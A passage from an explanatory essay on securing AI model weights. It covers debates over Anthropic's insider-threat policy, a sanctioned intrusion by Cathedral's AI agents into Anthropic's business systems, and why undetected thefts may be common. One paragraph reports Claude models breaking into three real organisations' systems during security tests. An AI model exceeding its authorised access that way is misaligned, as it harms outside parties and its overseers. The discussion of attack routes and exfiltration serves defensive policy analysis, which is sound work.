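1. The promise covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights run in ordinary data centres belonging to all three companies.
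3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the thieves would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access records.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, estimating around a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. The complaint was that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

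Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the clouds, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the May update put the scenario outside the policy. He counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders, and he doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. With models of that generation, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

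Karnofsky's reading raised a new problem because the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems that process weights, and many people at a cloud company can reach those machines without permission to open the weights. Habryka estimated that the definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky later explained that he had been thinking of people authorised to open the weights. The policy therefore covered cloud employees who could only reach the machines, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

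That left a technical disagreement about whether a cloud company's staff could get the weights out of a running machine. The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks support Habryka's position, since they require access to the hardware and host software that a cloud company already has. But neither attack was carried out on the machines that run Claude, which may use different chips and additional protections.

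Habryka's reading of the policy is more natural, since few people would think of a Google executive as an Anthropic insider. Karnofsky's view of the danger is also reasonable, because a cloud company caught stealing a customer's model would face prosecution and lose many other customers. Still, a regulator relying on the written promise would have had to follow an argument on an internet forum to learn whom it covered.

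Karnofsky concluded that the policy probably shouldn't have gone into so much detail. But without the detail, Habryka would have had nothing to check.

Anthropic replaced the policy in 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if other developers adopt them too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the company now promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The new policy does require Anthropic to publish a roadmap that covers security, so outsiders can at least compare its plans with its later reports.

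### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's office systems

In October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral tested some of Anthropic's defences from outside, under an Anthropic programme that invites researchers to look for flaws and report them. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier to sell AI security tools. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through commercial software that Anthropic uses for administration, sales, personnel and IT. Neither the suppliers nor the exact flaws are public.

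The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, which held basic account records and some contact details for customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, Claude's answers, source code or model weights.

The companies disagree about how impressive this was. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts could be true if Cathedral's 12-hour figure covers only the route that worked. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

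凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting, gives more detail on the dispute. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules, failing to disclose all it had done and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, and that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations.

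Both companies benefit if people believe their version. Cathedral is a security company that investors value at $1.4 billion, and an intrusion at a famous laboratory is good advertising for it. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought that managing the risk from connected outside software is difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have done it better.

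Anthropic's account suggests that its office systems are separate from its weights, since a break-in to the office systems didn't lead to the weights. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the intrusion would have tested that separation properly only if Cathedral had tried to reach the weights, which the rules of such programmes often forbid. A better test would give testers access to the personnel software and ask them to reach a dummy weight file from there.

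The separation also doesn't protect secrets kept on the office side. Cutting off an intruder on the first day would stop most of a 13-day weight transfer, but Cathedral had already read the messages. Messages about an unreleased model may contain know-how short enough to fit in a paragraph. Meeting transcripts and salary records could also help a spy work out which engineers handle the weights and who might accept a bribe. A company can reduce this risk by keeping technical discussion of its best models out of its general messaging system and limiting what outside software can read.

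### Why few known thefts prove little

Most of the best-documented leaks did not involve a leading company's best closed weights. Llama leaked after Meta had already sent it to outside researchers. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. Linwei Ding took documents, and Anthropic's packaging mistake exposed a program's code.

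Outsiders have also used a restricted model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, people from an online forum got access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said this had required only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess. Lindner, speaking to Fortune (2026), inferred that China must have breached the model too. A state could well have got access the same way, but that wouldn't have given it the weights.

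A short list of known thefts is weak evidence that the controls hold, because there is good reason to doubt that most thefts become known. Copying weights leaves the original in place, and the victim may not notice the intruder either. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, which Anthropic discovered by reviewing its own transcripts. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that two of the organisations said they hadn't detected anything and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often intrusions go undetected, and an AI laboratory probably monitors its weights more closely than these organisations monitored their servers.

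Companies that notice an intrusion may not tell the public. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. Legal duties to report don't necessarily make intrusions public, since a provider that follows the EU's code notifies the AI Office.

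Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen the company's weights in the past two years, and that the director would have had a 30% chance of hearing about such a theft. Having heard nothing, the director should lower the estimate only to about 15%. If the chance of hearing about a theft were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 2%. Better detection therefore makes hearing of no thefts more reassuring, as well as helping to stop them.

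There is some indirect evidence that certain companies don't have stolen weights. Alibaba would have had much less reason to collect Claude's answers on the scale that Anthropic alleges if it already had a copy of the model. But this doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence service, which might keep the weights to itself.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Critics can fairly object that the secrecy used to protect a closed model also makes its owner harder to scrutinise. Anthropic doesn't publish its egress rates, and Clinton couldn't explain how its cloud partners guard the weights. Habryka remained sceptical of an assurance that relied on Anthropic's word, but accepted that publishing more could help attackers.

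In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. By that standard, a laboratory could publish most of its security design and withhold the keys, the locations of its servers and the names of the people with access. If publishing the design would make the weights easy to steal, a former employee could do the same damage by revealing it. The principle applies less well to honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract and expose intruders. Anthropic uses them, but they are useless against a thief who knows which systems are decoys.

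Confidential inspection is another way to reconcile the two. An outside team can see everything, while the public learns which attacker the team imitated, how long it had, what the company put off limits and whether the team got the file. The company can also publish serious weaknesses once it has fixed them. Anthropic said in 2025 that outside audits of its early ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions for improvement, but it didn't describe the suggestions, so readers can't tell how serious the problems were.

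An auditor that the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor instead, though the AI Office's small evaluation unit would need outside help to supervise many such inspections.

Keeping weights closed also makes the model harder to study. A provider can let researchers use its machines to look for hidden faults in a model's internal workings, under the same egress limits and approval rules as its staff. But each visitor is another person who might steal something, and the provider can turn away researchers who have criticised it. A government institute could choose the researchers instead, if the provider were willing to give people it hadn't picked access to its most valuable files.
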